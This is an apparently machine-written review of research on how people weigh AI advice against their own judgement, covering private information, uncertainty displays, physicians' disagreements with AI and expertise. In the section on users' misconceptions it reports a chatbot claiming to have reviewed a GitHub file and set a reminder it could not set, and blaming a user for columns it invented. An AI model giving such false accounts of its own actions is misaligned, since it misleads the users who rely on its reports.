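A person can know how often a model is right without knowing what its answers are based on. The doctor using the mole classifier may not know which facts about this patient it received, which images its developers used to train it, or how accurately anyone could predict the outcome from such facts.

If she knows the classifier's inputs, she can tell whether she has any information to add. Knowing about the training data helps her judge whether the published accuracy figure is likely to hold for this patient. If the outcome is mostly a matter of chance, she has little reason to think she could avoid the classifier's errors by deciding for herself.

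### Private information

Users often have facts that a model lacks. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that uses only recordings of brain activity to predict whether comatose patients will recover after a cardiac arrest. The physician may also have other test results. In schools, teachers compared an AI system's recommendations with what they could see and hear, such as students' body language, and sometimes decided that a recommendation didn't fit the situation.

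To use a fact about their own case well, a person has to know whether the model already has it. Suppose that a model values a house at $200,000 and that a renovated kitchen adds $30,000. If the model had no information about the kitchen, the right estimate is $230,000, but a buyer who assumes it did will stay at $200,000. If the model's estimate already includes the kitchen, a buyer who assumes otherwise will add the $30,000 a second time.

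### The same weight in every case

When the answer is a number, people can settle on a figure between their own estimate and the AI's. Researchers measure how far they move with the weight of advice:

$$w = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{AI's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Someone who first estimates 80, sees that the AI's estimate is 100 and settles on 95 has given the AI a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 means ignoring the AI's estimate, and a weight of 1 means adopting it.

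The best weight to give an algorithm's prediction depends on what the person knows about the case. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, proposed that people tend to use much the same weight every time, whether or not they have valuable private information. They call this naive advice weighting. In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. They were biased towards a constant weight, which increased prediction error by 20% to 61%. They followed the algorithm too closely when they had useful private information and not closely enough when they had none.

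An invented example shows where the error comes from. An algorithm predicts sales of 100 units for each of two products but has no information about a promotion that will add 60 units to one product's sales. The person knows about the promotion but underestimates ordinary sales by 20 units.

| | Ordinary product | Product on promotion |
|---|---|---|
| True sales | 100 | 160 |
| Algorithm's prediction | 100 | 100 |
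| Person's own prediction | 80 | 140 |
| Average of the two predictions | 90 | 120 |
| Algorithm's prediction plus the promotion | 100 | 160 |

Averaging gives errors of 10 and 40 units. The person could do better by using the algorithm's forecast for the ordinary product and their own for the promoted one, with errors of 0 and 20. The approach in the last row is better still because it combines the algorithm's estimate of ordinary sales with the person's knowledge of the promotion.

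Balakrishnan and colleagues tested two remedies. In a second experiment, they told people which features the algorithm used, but not how it turned them into a prediction. This reduced prediction error by 25%. In a third, they encouraged people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information, as in the last row of the table. This reduced error by 34%. The figures come from separate experiments, so the difference between them is only a rough guide to how much the second remedy adds.

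Adjusting the algorithm's prediction works only if people judge the effect of their private information reasonably well. If the person in the example thought the promotion would add 120 units, they would predict 220 and be off by 60. Averaging their own prediction of 200 with the algorithm's 100 would give 150, only 10 units off.

### Reminders of what the model cannot see

Kenneth Holstein and colleagues tested whether an on-screen reminder of what information a model lacks helps people make better predictions. They asked 664 people in the United States to predict the sale prices of 24 houses. Participants saw eight features of each house and a price predicted by a linear regression. The researchers had withheld three of the features from the model: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the materials and finish. This lowered the model's accuracy from 80.6% to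 69.8%.

One group received no notice that the model lacked these features. A second group received a notice at the start, and a third also saw a reminder beside every house. All participants learned the true price after each of the first 12 houses. The researchers compared the groups on the last 12, for which participants did not learn the true price.

| | How much closer people came to the true price than the model |
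|---|---|
| No notice | $17,466 |
| Notice at the start | $15,560 |
| Notice at the start and reminders | $20,226 |

People in every group did better than the model, but neither kind of notice improved their accuracy significantly. Most participants had apparently learned to use the withheld features anyway. Across the groups, 80% mentioned at least one when describing how they made their predictions. One person who received no notice predicted higher prices than the model for houses rated above 6 and lower prices for the rest.

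People can therefore learn to correct for missing information without knowing it is missing, if they see enough outcomes. The experiment made this easy by using only eight features and giving participants the answer immediately for each of the first 12 houses. Kenneth Holstein and colleagues suggest that reminders might help more when people have to consider many more features.

The reminders did change how about a quarter of participants made their predictions: those who had spent a lot of time browsing homes online. Without reminders, these participants seemed to rely mainly on their own reading of all eight features. One of them said the model's predictions had not helped at all, partly because the model was missing information. That reasoning is doubtful, because a model that lacks three features may still weigh the other five better than a person does. With reminders, the experienced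 participants' predictions followed a combination of the model's prediction and the three missing features much more closely.

The notice at the start made less experienced participants' predictions worse when no reminders followed. Kenneth Holstein and colleagues suggest that knowing something was missing led these participants to make the wrong adjustments. Reminders beside each house that named the missing features seemed to prevent this.

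People who know that the model lacks a feature may still not know how much to adjust for it. The type of heating was a good predictor of price on its own, but adding it to the model would have raised accuracy by only 0.8%, compared with 6.2% for the materials rating. The model's existing features already accounted for most of the effect of heating, so a person who corrected fully for it would count much of that effect twice.

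*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses this kind of overlap mathematically. In its model, a person imperfectly combines private information with an AI's recommendation, and the benefit of the AI depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows. The paper also considers correlation neglect, the mistake of treating overlapping information as independent.

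### Child-welfare workers and risk scores

Workers on child-welfare hotlines decide which reports of possible maltreatment to investigate. A model can estimate the risk from administrative records about the child and family, but only the worker hears what the caller says. In 2020, De-Arteaga and colleagues examined past decisions by workers who had seen such risk scores, some of which were erroneous. According to Kenneth Holstein and colleagues' description of the findings, the workers used other information to avoid missing cases that needed attention, rather than following the scores indiscriminately.

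The workers' conversations with callers gave them an advantage over the model, but a low number of omissions is not enough to show that they used that advantage well. A worker who investigated every call would never miss a case but would also carry out many needless investigations. Judging the workers' decisions therefore requires counting both missed cases and needless investigations.

In later interviews, workers also said they were unsure which information the model had and wanted the system to make clearer how the score complemented their other information. For example, a worker who hears that a parent has been in prison may not know whether the score already accounts for this.

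People with private information do not always improve a decision by overriding an algorithm. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which many judges did worse when they overrode algorithmic recommendations. People can give a fact too much weight because they observed it themselves.

Guo and Spiess study the opposite situation, in which the system has the whole file and shows the person only part of it. Suppose a program picks out the most unusual facts in each job application. A manager who knows this can infer that whatever the program left out is fairly ordinary. Guo and Spiess call such a reader sophisticated. A naive reader ignores how the program chose the facts and fills the gaps with a best guess.

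A way of selecting facts that is ideal for sophisticated readers can be arbitrarily bad for naive ones. In a simulation using data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul, choosing up to ten features separately for each home cut the simulated readers' loss by more than half, compared with showing the same features for every home. It also worked better than showing all 43 available features, because extra facts can mislead a reader who interprets them imperfectly. No real people took part, so the simulation does not show how sophisticated actual readers are.

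### What users assume a chatbot can reach

Users of a chatbot may not know whether it can open a web page, run a program or retrieve an earlier conversation. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) searched for signs of such confusion in public records of conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The chatbot in these conversations ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. It handled only text and could not access the web, run code or remember previous conversations.

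A language model screened 11,429 conversations involving the programming language Python, and the researchers read the 754 that remained after screening and cleaning. In 450 of these, they found a request that assumed the chatbot had an ability it lacked. The table shows the four most common kinds. The last column counts IP addresses, which roughly correspond to users.

| Ability the request presupposed | Conversations | Share with an explicit refusal | Users who made such requests in more than one conversation |
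|---|---|---|---|
| Reading web pages or other online sources | 221 | 25% | 18% |
| Calculating like a calculator | 85 | 26% | 9% |
| Running code | 84 | 36% | 10% |
| Producing images, sound or other non-text output | 62 | 63% | 0% |

In many of the other conversations, the chatbot answered as if it had the ability. It claimed to have reviewed a file on the code-sharing site GitHub and to have set a reminder for a phone call.

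In one conversation, a user asked a chatbot for a program to analyse a weather dataset and gave only the dataset's web address. The chatbot could not open the address, and the program it wrote referred to columns that did not exist. When the program failed, the chatbot told the user to check that the dataset contained those columns. For a well-known dataset about passengers on the *Titanic*, however, the chatbot used the correct column names, presumably because the model had learned them in training. To a user, it would look as if the chatbot had read the file.

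Users may be more likely to correct their assumptions after a failure they can see. A person who asks for a picture and gets none can tell that something is wrong, whereas an invented summary of a web page can look just like a real one. This would explain why nobody in the records asked for non-text output in more than one conversation. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest an alternative, that people who met an obvious failure may have stopped using the chatbot.

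The records show what people asked for, which is only indirect evidence of what they believed. Some users may have been testing the chatbot or pasting in homework without considering whether the chatbot could do every part. The 450 conversations also do not show how common these misconceptions are, because the screening missed an unknown number of cases.

Many chatbots can now search the web and run code, so some of these requests would be reasonable today. But two products based on the same language model can have different abilities, and some abilities may be available only to paying users. O'Brien and colleagues recommend displaying a chatbot's abilities outside the conversation, since its own description of them may be wrong.

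### Training data and unfamiliar cases

Models tend to be less reliable on cases unlike those in their training data. *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) compares this to asking an estate agent who knows rural homes to value a luxury home in a city. A distribution shift is a systematic difference between a model's training cases and the cases it receives in use.

A shift in the mix of cases can make a published accuracy figure misleading even if the model stays the same. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of common moles and 55% of a rare kind. In the hospital where the developers tested it, one mole in ten was rare, so its overall accuracy was 91%. In a clinic where half the moles are rare, its accuracy is 75%.

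A doctor at this clinic is right on 80% of both common and rare moles. If she believes the published figure, she will follow the classifier every time and do worse than she would alone. If she knows that its training data included few rare moles, she can follow it only on the common ones and be right on 87.5% of all moles.

Users can't always tell when a case is unlike the model's training data, because a mole that looks ordinary to a doctor may not resemble any of the training images. Software can compare a new case with the training data and warn users when it is very different. Kenneth Holstein and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that such simple warnings may help people use a model more effectively.

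Training data also become outdated. In six of the conversations that O'Brien and colleagues studied, users asked for code that worked with the latest version of a software library, although the model's training data ended at a fixed date. The chatbot mentioned that date in three of these conversations. In the other three it gave no warning, and two of those users then seemed to have trouble with the code. One eventually worked out that the version was outdated and supplied a link to the current documentation.

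People's earlier decisions can also determine which cases enter the training data. In child welfare, for example, the result of an investigation exists only if a worker decided to investigate. This is called the selective labels problem because the outcome, or label, is known for only some cases.

In a hypothetical set of 100 calls, all the families have similar records. Twenty callers describe something alarming, and workers investigate only those calls. Twelve of the investigations lead to a child being placed outside the home. Investigating the other 80 calls would have led to four more placements.

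| | Calls | Placements if investigated | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming calls | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Other calls | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| All calls | 100 | 16 | 16% |

A model trained only on the investigated calls will estimate a 60% risk for every family with such a record. A worker who knows how these cases were selected can tell that the estimate is far too high for a call with nothing alarming in it. Statistical corrections exist, but they assume that the people who selected the cases had no relevant information that the model lacks. Here, the workers used such information to decide which calls to investigate.

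### Noise and the limits of the model

Two houses with the same recorded features can sell for different prices because of chance or something nobody recorded. Joshua Holstein and colleagues describe this aleatoric uncertainty to users as "data uncertainty". They use "knowledge uncertainty" for epistemic uncertainty, which arises when a model has seen too few similar examples or is too simple.

In theory, these two sources should affect reliance differently. Let the AI's and the person's estimates of the typical price for a house with these features have independent errors, with variances $s_A^2$ and $s_H^2$. The actual price also varies around the typical price by an amount that neither can foresee, with variance $s_N^2$. If the person gives the AI a weight of $w$, the expected squared error of the final estimate is

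$$w^2 s_A^2 + (1-w)^2 s_H^2 + s_N^2$$

The best weight is therefore

$$w = \frac{s_H^2}{s_H^2+s_A^2}$$

The noise $s_N^2$ does not appear in this formula because it affects both estimates equally. If the person's typical error is $40,000 and the AI's is $20,000, the best weight on the AI's estimate is 0.8, however much prices vary by chance. If the AI's typical error rises to $40,000 because it has seen few similar houses, the best weight falls to 0.5.

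This rule doesn't apply when a person has private information. If some of the apparent noise comes from a feature they can see but the AI can't, such as a road outside the house, they should depart from the AI's estimate.

Joshua Holstein and colleagues ran two experiments, with 80 participants each, to test how people respond to the two sources. Participants first took a tutorial on uncertainty and had to pass a comprehension test to continue. They then estimated a house's price, saw simulated AI advice given as a price range, and could revise their estimate. The researchers used the middle of the range to measure the weight of advice.

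In the first experiment, one group learned that the ranges reflected data uncertainty, and the other learned that they reflected knowledge uncertainty. Both groups relied less on the advice when the range was wider. The decline looked somewhat steeper in the knowledge uncertainty group, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

People in both groups were sensible to rely less on wider ranges, because wider ranges meant less accurate advice. The researchers had moved the midpoint of each range away from the true price in proportion to the stated uncertainty, whichever label it carried. The result therefore does not show that people were wrong to treat the sources alike.

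In the second experiment, all participants saw a range for the total uncertainty. Half also saw separate ratings for data and knowledge uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high". The extra ratings did not significantly change average reliance, where the mean weight was 0.45 with them and 0.48 without them.

Among the people who saw separate ratings, both sources of uncertainty reduced reliance. The average weight on the advice was 0.88 when both ratings were very low and 0.18 when both were very high. The median weight when both were very high was zero, so at least half of those responses did not move towards the advice. The effects of the two sources did not differ significantly at any level. Reliance seemed to fall slightly faster with data uncertainty, whereas the opposite had seemed true in the first experiment.

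The ratings ranked each kind of uncertainty separately, so "very high" could represent different amounts for data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty, which made comparisons between them imprecise. An exploratory analysis suggested that people rejected advice more often when they saw high uncertainty broken down by source, although the evidence was borderline for knowledge uncertainty.

A low weight also doesn't always mean the person distrusts the advice. In both experiments, people moved less towards the middle of the range when their first estimate was already inside it. If someone estimates $210,000 and the AI gives a range of $180,000 to $240,000, they may see the advice as confirmation and keep their estimate.

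In *More Than Confidence Scores*, Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026) found a clearer difference in an experiment where 240 people predicted health insurance costs. Showing either kind of uncertainty reduced reliance compared with showing none, but uncertainty from randomness in the data reduced it more than uncertainty from limits in the model's knowledge. Showing uncertainty also modestly improved people's satisfaction and their ratings of the system's usefulness.

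This finding goes against the formula, in which noise that affects everyone equally gives people no reason to prefer their own estimate. This may be because some people took "randomness in the data" to mean that the data were poor. Others may have thought they knew something about insurance costs that the model had missed, which could justify relying on it less.

The house-price experiments neither confirm nor rule out such a difference. They had only 80 participants each, so they could have missed a modest effect, and the insurance experiment used a different task. In all three experiments, people relied less on advice when they learned that it was uncertain. The experiments provide little evidence that people use the source of the uncertainty to work out whether their own judgement would be any better.

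## How people decide when they and the AI disagree

People usually keep their answer when an AI agrees with it. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024), people judged photographs of moles with AI advice, and they changed their first answer in only 6 of the 375 cases where the AI agreed with it. Keeping the answer makes sense if the person and the AI seldom make the same mistake, but any mistake they do share goes uncorrected. When the answers conflict, the person knows that at least one is wrong and has to look for reasons to doubt themselves or the AI.

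### Monitoring oneself and monitoring the system

Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?*, studied this search by asking physicians to think aloud. In the main experiment, 47 medical students and junior doctors decided whether patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease. They saw a CT scan for each patient. In two of three cases, they also saw lung measurements that software had estimated from the scan and a recommendation of "COPD" or "NO COPD". The researchers wrote the recommendations, one right and one wrong for each participant, and told participants that the advice was 90% accurate. The scan and the measurements always pointed to the right diagnosis, so participants had enough information to recognise wrong advice.

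Participants were right in 77% of cases without advice, 90% with correct advice and 55% with wrong advice. Of the 44 who noticed the wrong recommendation, 36 had first leaned towards the right diagnosis, but only 24 gave it in the end, so at least a third of those 36 gave up a correct view.

Jussupow and colleagues extrapolated these results to advice that really is right 90% of the time. People's accuracy would then be about 87%, higher than if they worked alone but lower than if they followed every recommendation.

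The physicians' comments showed two kinds of checking: assessing their own judgement (self-monitoring) and assessing the AI's (system monitoring). Either can rest only on a general belief, such as "I'm not an expert" or "the system has learned from a lot of data", or it can involve the case itself, as when a physician retraces their reading of the scan or asks which measurement led the AI to its answer. Jussupow and colleagues found that physicians handled disagreements in several ways, and in most of them the physicians left something unchecked.

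| Pattern | What the physician does | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the AI | Trusts their own ability and looks no further | Rejects right advice |
| Favouring the AI | Trusts the AI's ability and looks no further | Accepts wrong advice |
| Self-justification | Rechecks the evidence for their own diagnosis but not for the AI's | Repeats their own mistake |
| Supporting the AI | Looks for evidence that the AI is right | Accepts wrong advice |
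| Explaining away | Looks for a reason why the AI went wrong | Rejects right advice |
| Active consideration | Examines both diagnoses against the evidence | Takes more time and effort |

One physician had found several signs of COPD when he noticed that the AI recommended "NO COPD". He considered that he might be wrong, but not that the AI might be. He settled on emphysema, a form of lung damage that can be a symptom of COPD, because this let him call the patient ill without contradicting the AI.

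Another physician rejected the AI's advice because she thought a single density value had led it to the wrong diagnosis. She was right to reject the advice, but her reason was mistaken, because that value also pointed to the right diagnosis. Similar reasoning could have led her to reject correct advice.

Physicians who explained the advice away were about as confident afterwards as those who examined both sides (average ratings of 3.34 and 3.30). Those who simply favoured the AI were the least confident, at 1.81. A physician's confidence after a disagreement therefore does not reliably show whether they examined the evidence.

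The timing of the recommendation also affected how people used it. In a further experiment, 21 novices saw the AI's recommendation only after studying the other information. They built their diagnosis on it less often than the main group did, but ignored it much more often. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from the main group's, although a difference would be hard to detect with so few people.

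These patterns depend on what people said aloud and how the researchers sorted their comments. Thinking aloud may also have made some physicians more careful than usual. The study is good evidence that the patterns exist, but it is too small to show how common each is.

### How far confidence predicts switching

In the mole study by Cao and colleagues, 50 participants with no medical training in diagnosing skin cancer memorised five warning signs and then judged 15 photographs, 3 of which showed melanomas. They answered "cancer" or "benign" and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, both before and after seeing a neural network's answer. The network was right on 12 of the 15.

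Participants were right 53% of the time before seeing the AI's advice and 67% of the time after. The AI was right 80% of the time. The published counts show how participants handled disagreements with the AI.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 289 | 86 |
| Person switched to the AI's answer | 154 | 46 |
| Share switched | 53% | 53% |

People were no more likely to switch when the AI was right than when it was wrong. They still improved by 14 percentage points, because the AI was right in 77% of the disagreements. If a person switches with the same probability $s$ whether the advice is right or wrong, their final accuracy is

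$$(1-s)\,p + s\,q$$

where $p$ is their own accuracy and $q$ is the AI's. With the figures from this study, the formula gives 67%, which is what Cao and colleagues observed. The result always lies between $p$ and $q$, so someone who switches this way can never do better than both.

For each additional 10 points of confidence participants had in their first answer, their odds of switching fell by about a third. This did not help them switch in the right cases, because they were no more confident when their first answer was right than when it was wrong.

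Participants also differed widely, with some never switching and others switching every time. A statistical model with six significant predictors, including the participant's age and confidence and the AI's confidence, still explained switching only moderately well.

Participants who first answered "cancer" had 60% lower odds of switching than those who first answered "benign". For example, if a person who started with "benign" had a 50% chance of switching, an equally confident person who started with "cancer" would have a chance of about 29%. Participants initially called 59% of the moles cancer, although only 20% were. Of the 249 final errors, 215 were false alarms.

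Cao and colleagues suspect that people were afraid of missing a cancer. If so, some of this apparent under-reliance was reasonable, because missing a melanoma is worse than raising a false alarm. But participants received the same $8 gift card however they answered, so they had nothing real at stake. They had also just memorised a list of warning signs, and may have seen signs that weren't there. The study can't separate these explanations.

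In *Why not both?*, Papantonis and Belle (2023) asked 112 people to predict whether someone earned more than $100,000 a year, with help from a model built from decision trees. They varied confidence by selecting 56 cases that covered every combination of high or low human confidence with high or low model confidence. Both kinds of confidence affected reliance, and people's self-confidence also influenced how accurate they were with the model's help. This design provides stronger evidence than a correlation, although the cases that make people unsure may differ from the others in other ways.

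Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions*, use "user uncertainty" to mean how often people in general get a case wrong, rather than how sure any one person feels. Their uncertain cases included handwritten digits with missing strokes and digits that could be either a 4 or a 9. More knowledge of handwriting might help with a missing stroke, but it can't settle what a truly ambiguous digit is, so this measure mixes epistemic and irreducible uncertainty.

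In two studies, 659 people identified digits and 665 judged whether reviews were positive or negative, with advice from neural networks. User uncertainty and the AI's correctness both affected decisions. People relied mainly on the digit or review itself, and were usually overconfident. In the mole study, the AI's correctness made no difference to switching, perhaps because novices had little basis for checking its answer, whereas almost anyone can read a digit.

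Cau and colleagues found that the style of explanation also mattered. They compared explanations that supported different kinds of reasoning. Those that supported inductive reasoning, which draws a general conclusion from particular instances, were the most persuasive in both tasks, even when the AI was wrong. So when people are looking for reasons to doubt themselves, an explanation can provide one that has little to do with whether the advice is right.

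### Inferring reliance from final answers

Many real systems don't record a person's own answer before showing them the AI's. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, developed a cognitive model that infers how much people rely on an AI when that first answer is missing.

A simplified example shows the principle. Suppose that, without advice, a person calls 30% of a certain kind of blurred picture a "dog". When the AI recommends "dog" for such pictures, they give that answer 65% of the time. If they switch with probability $r$ whenever they would have answered something else, then

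$$0.30 + 0.70\,r = 0.65$$

and $r$ is 0.5. The person adopts the AI's answer in half of the disagreements, even though nobody observed a single disagreement.

The full model lets reliance vary with both the person's confidence and the AI's, so it can describe someone who follows the AI mainly when they are unsure and the AI is confident. Tejeda and colleagues tested the model in two experiments, one where people saw the advice with the problem and another where they answered before seeing the advice. The inferred strategies closely matched people's behaviour.

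This approach assumes that people judge a case the same way with and without advice. If a recommendation makes them look at the picture again and see the dog for themselves, the approach counts this as reliance.

Some of the same researchers found that people can use advice well. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) found no automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice too readily. Giving people an AI's answer therefore does not inevitably lead them to over-rely on it.

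An average reliance rate can also fail to match anyone in the group. If half of the people always follow the AI and the other half never do, the average is 50%, and telling everyone to rely on the AI more would suit only some of them. *Mix and Match* addresses this by treating the population as a mixture of distinct types, each with its own way of using advice, and infers the types from people's decisions.

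### Revising a belief

A person can become less sure of an answer without changing it. To observe such changes in confidence, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked participants for probabilities in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*. "DGP" stands for data-generating process, here meaning how the AI's recommendations are produced.

In the experiment, 377 people looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. They then saw a recommendation, "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", from a model trained to estimate ages, and could revise their estimate. Only half of the participants learned how accurate the AI was.

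Kovach and colleagues compared the revisions with Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{recommendation} \mid \text{over 21})}{P(\text{recommendation} \mid \text{under 21})}$$

The AI answered "Over 21" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were under. An answer of "Over 21" should therefore multiply the odds that someone is over 21 by 2.75, and "Under 21" should divide them by 4. The table applies this rule to typical first estimates and compares the results with people's approximate average revisions.

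| First estimate that the person is over 21 | Recommendation | Estimate under Bayes' rule | People's final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | 7% | 32% |
| 45% | Over 21 | 69% | 53% |
| 70% | Over 21 | 87% | 70% |
| 55% | Under 21 | 23% | 47% |
| 97.6% | Under 21 | 91% | 78% |

People reacted too little to the AI's answer when they were unsure and too much when they had been almost certain of the opposite answer. When the AI agreed with them, they hardly reacted. Overall, they left 79% of their estimates unchanged.

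The strong reactions may partly correct for overconfidence. Someone who reports a 2.5% chance but would admit on reflection to 15% should move to 33% under Bayes' rule, which is close to what people did. Kovach and colleagues partly allowed for this by letting a Bayesian-style model start from less extreme beliefs when people had reported 0% or 100%. That model still fitted the data worse than the alternatives.

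Bayes' rule also gives no single right answer here. The calculation assumes that, among people of the same true age group, the AI's errors are unrelated to the participant's. If both tend to mistake the same mature-looking teenagers for adults, an "Over 21" from the AI is weaker evidence than the formula implies. To correct for this, participants would need to know how the AI performs on faces that give them the same impression as this one, and even the informed group did not know that. For any first estimate between 0% and 100%, some belief about the AI would justify any revision. The table therefore shows how far people departed from one reasonable benchmark, but not that they were irrational.

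A simpler rule described the average revisions much better. Under this rule, people first ask whether their estimate already fits the recommendation. If they think the person is 70% likely to be over 21 and the AI answers "More likely Over 21", they change nothing. If their estimate doesn't fit, they move part of the way to 50%:

$$\text{final estimate} = 0.44 \times \text{first estimate} + 0.56 \times 50\%$$

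Someone who starts at 10% and sees "Over 21" moves to 32%. This rule captured 91% of the predictable variation in average revisions, compared with 42% for a flexible version of Bayes' rule.

Taken literally, the rule would never lead anyone to change a yes-or-no answer, because a person who moves only part of the way to 50% stays on the same side of it. Kovach and colleagues therefore also tested a version in which people differ in how strongly they interpret "more likely". Someone who takes the phrase to mean at least 68% can cross 50%. This version fitted 62% of participants better than the flexible Bayesian rule, which fitted the other 38% better.

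Information about the AI's accuracy hardly changed how people revised their estimates. This may be because informed and uninformed participants ended up with similar beliefs about that accuracy. On average, the informed group thought the AI was right 68% of the time and the uninformed group thought 67%, while the true figure was 76%. When an estimate on the correct side of 50% is counted as right, participants' accuracy rose from 62% to 66%, and 91% of them still ended up less accurate than the AI.

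### Trust and self-confidence

Papantonis and Belle describe a 1994 human-factors study in which Lee and Moray found that people used automation only when they trusted its capabilities more than their own. Otherwise, they tended to do the task by hand.

The account predicts that people will follow the AI when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence. This resembles the rule for the best decision, but it compares what people believe about their own accuracy and the AI's instead of the true values. The account can therefore explain a bad decision as a sensible comparison of two wrong estimates.

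It correctly predicts the direction of several effects. In the mole study, people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch. In the experiment by Kovach and colleagues, people put about 3 percentage points more weight on the AI's recommendations for each 10 points they added to their estimate of its accuracy, and about 3 points less for each 10 points of added confidence in their own first estimates. These effects were modest, since the average weight was 34%. People answered the questions about trust and confidence after the last photograph, so their answers may have reflected how they remembered behaving.

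The direction of these effects is easier to test than the prediction that people switch exactly when $T$ exceeds $S$. Testing that prediction requires measuring both as probabilities of being right on the same case. Researchers often measure trust as an estimate of accuracy but self-confidence on a scale from "not confident" to "extremely confident", so a score of 70 on one can't be compared directly with a score of 70 on the other.

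Stakes are one factor the account leaves out. Of two people in the mole study with equal confidence in themselves and equal trust in the AI, the one who had answered "cancer" was less likely to switch. To cover this, the account would have to include how serious each mistake would be.

Effort also affects how people decide. Two physicians with the same trust and self-confidence may reach different diagnoses because only one looks at the scan again. In Huang and colleagues' model, a worker may even delegate to an AI they know is less accurate than they are in order to save effort.

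People also tend to stay close to their first answer. According to Papantonis and Belle, a 2003 study by De Vries and colleagues found that people have a basic bias towards trusting their own abilities over the model. The account could allow for this bias by requiring trust in the model to exceed self-confidence by some margin. But a fixed margin would not explain why the physicians ignored the AI more often when they saw its advice last. Forming a view first may have anchored them, or it may have given them better reasons for that view.

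The account also does not predict that people who had been almost certain would revise their estimates so much. If self-confidence makes people less responsive to advice, this group should have revised the least. But their average estimate stayed on its original side of 50%, so the finding is consistent with confident people seldom changing their final answer.

Finally, people's trust in the AI may change as they work for reasons other than how accurate they think it is. *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* argues that emotions such as trust can drive reliance, and criticises earlier models for treating reliance purely as a cost-benefit analysis. A person who has just seen the AI make an embarrassing mistake may reject its next answer even though their estimate of its accuracy has barely changed.

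### How often correction succeeds

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The average shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combinations lost performance in tasks that involved making decisions and did significantly better in those that involved creating content.

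When people outperformed the AI on their own, the two together tended to do better than either alone, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone.

Switching to the AI's answer indiscriminately always gives an accuracy between the person's and the AI's, so it can't explain the gains in decision tasks. People who did better than both their own unaided accuracy and the AI's must have accepted right advice more readily than wrong advice. One plausible reason is that the knowledge that makes someone good at a task also helps them recognise the AI's mistakes. But the experiments in the two groups also differed in their tasks and AI systems, so the comparison doesn't prove this.

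The averages are net results, so they don't show how many of the AI's errors people corrected. A person who catches ten errors and wrongly overrules the AI ten times is as accurate as one who follows it every time. The experiments also took place before mid-2023, with systems that were often much weaker than current ones. If this pattern holds as AI systems overtake people at more tasks, letting people make the final decision will lower accuracy more often than raise it, unless they get better at telling when the AI is wrong.

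## How experience and domain expertise change reliance

Most of the experiments described so far recruited novices, but hospitals and banks mainly give AI systems to professionals. Professionals usually know the task better than novices and may also be more certain of their own judgement, but they cannot tell from either how accurate the AI is.

### Four characteristics that studies often merge

Studies that compare "experts" with "non-experts" often mix up four characteristics, each of which should affect a person's knowledge differently.

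| Characteristic | Knowledge it should improve | What it may leave unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Domain expertise: training and experience in the field | Task knowledge, including which facts about a case matter | Knowledge of where the AI errs |
| Perceived expertise: how expert people think they are | None, since it is only a belief about their own task knowledge | All three kinds |
| AI literacy: general understanding of how AI works and fails | General expectations about models and training data | Knowledge of this model and this task |
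| Experience with the particular model | Model knowledge, if people find out when it was wrong | Task knowledge |

A radiologist with twenty years of experience may be using a classifier for the first time. A computer science student may understand how the classifier works but be unable to read X-rays. A nurse who has used it every day for a year may have noticed that it misreads images of patients with pacemakers.

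McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, measured two of these characteristics separately. They asked 95 people, mostly students and researchers, to predict apartment rents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, before and after seeing a linear regression's prediction. The 67 people who had lived in or near the city started closer to the model's predictions than the others did and changed their estimates less after seeing them, but both groups ended up about equally close to the model.

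So a small change can mean that a person needed little correction. But the people who knew the city started closer to the model's predictions, so they would also have ended closer if both groups had given the model the same weight. They didn't, which suggests that they gave it somewhat less weight. The experiment can't show whether they were right to do so, because the researchers used the model's own predictions as the true prices.

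Experience with machine learning had no clear effect on how much people changed their estimates. People who had worked with it a few times changed their estimates the most, and people with little or no understanding of it changed them the least. However, the differences were not statistically significant, and the least experienced group had only 13 members.

### The claim that experts under-rely and novices over-rely

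A common claim is that experts reject good advice because they prefer their own judgement, while novices accept bad advice because they can't recognise it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Logg and colleagues as evidence. In that study, professional forecasters were less willing than lay people to use an algorithm's advice, which made their forecasts less accurate.

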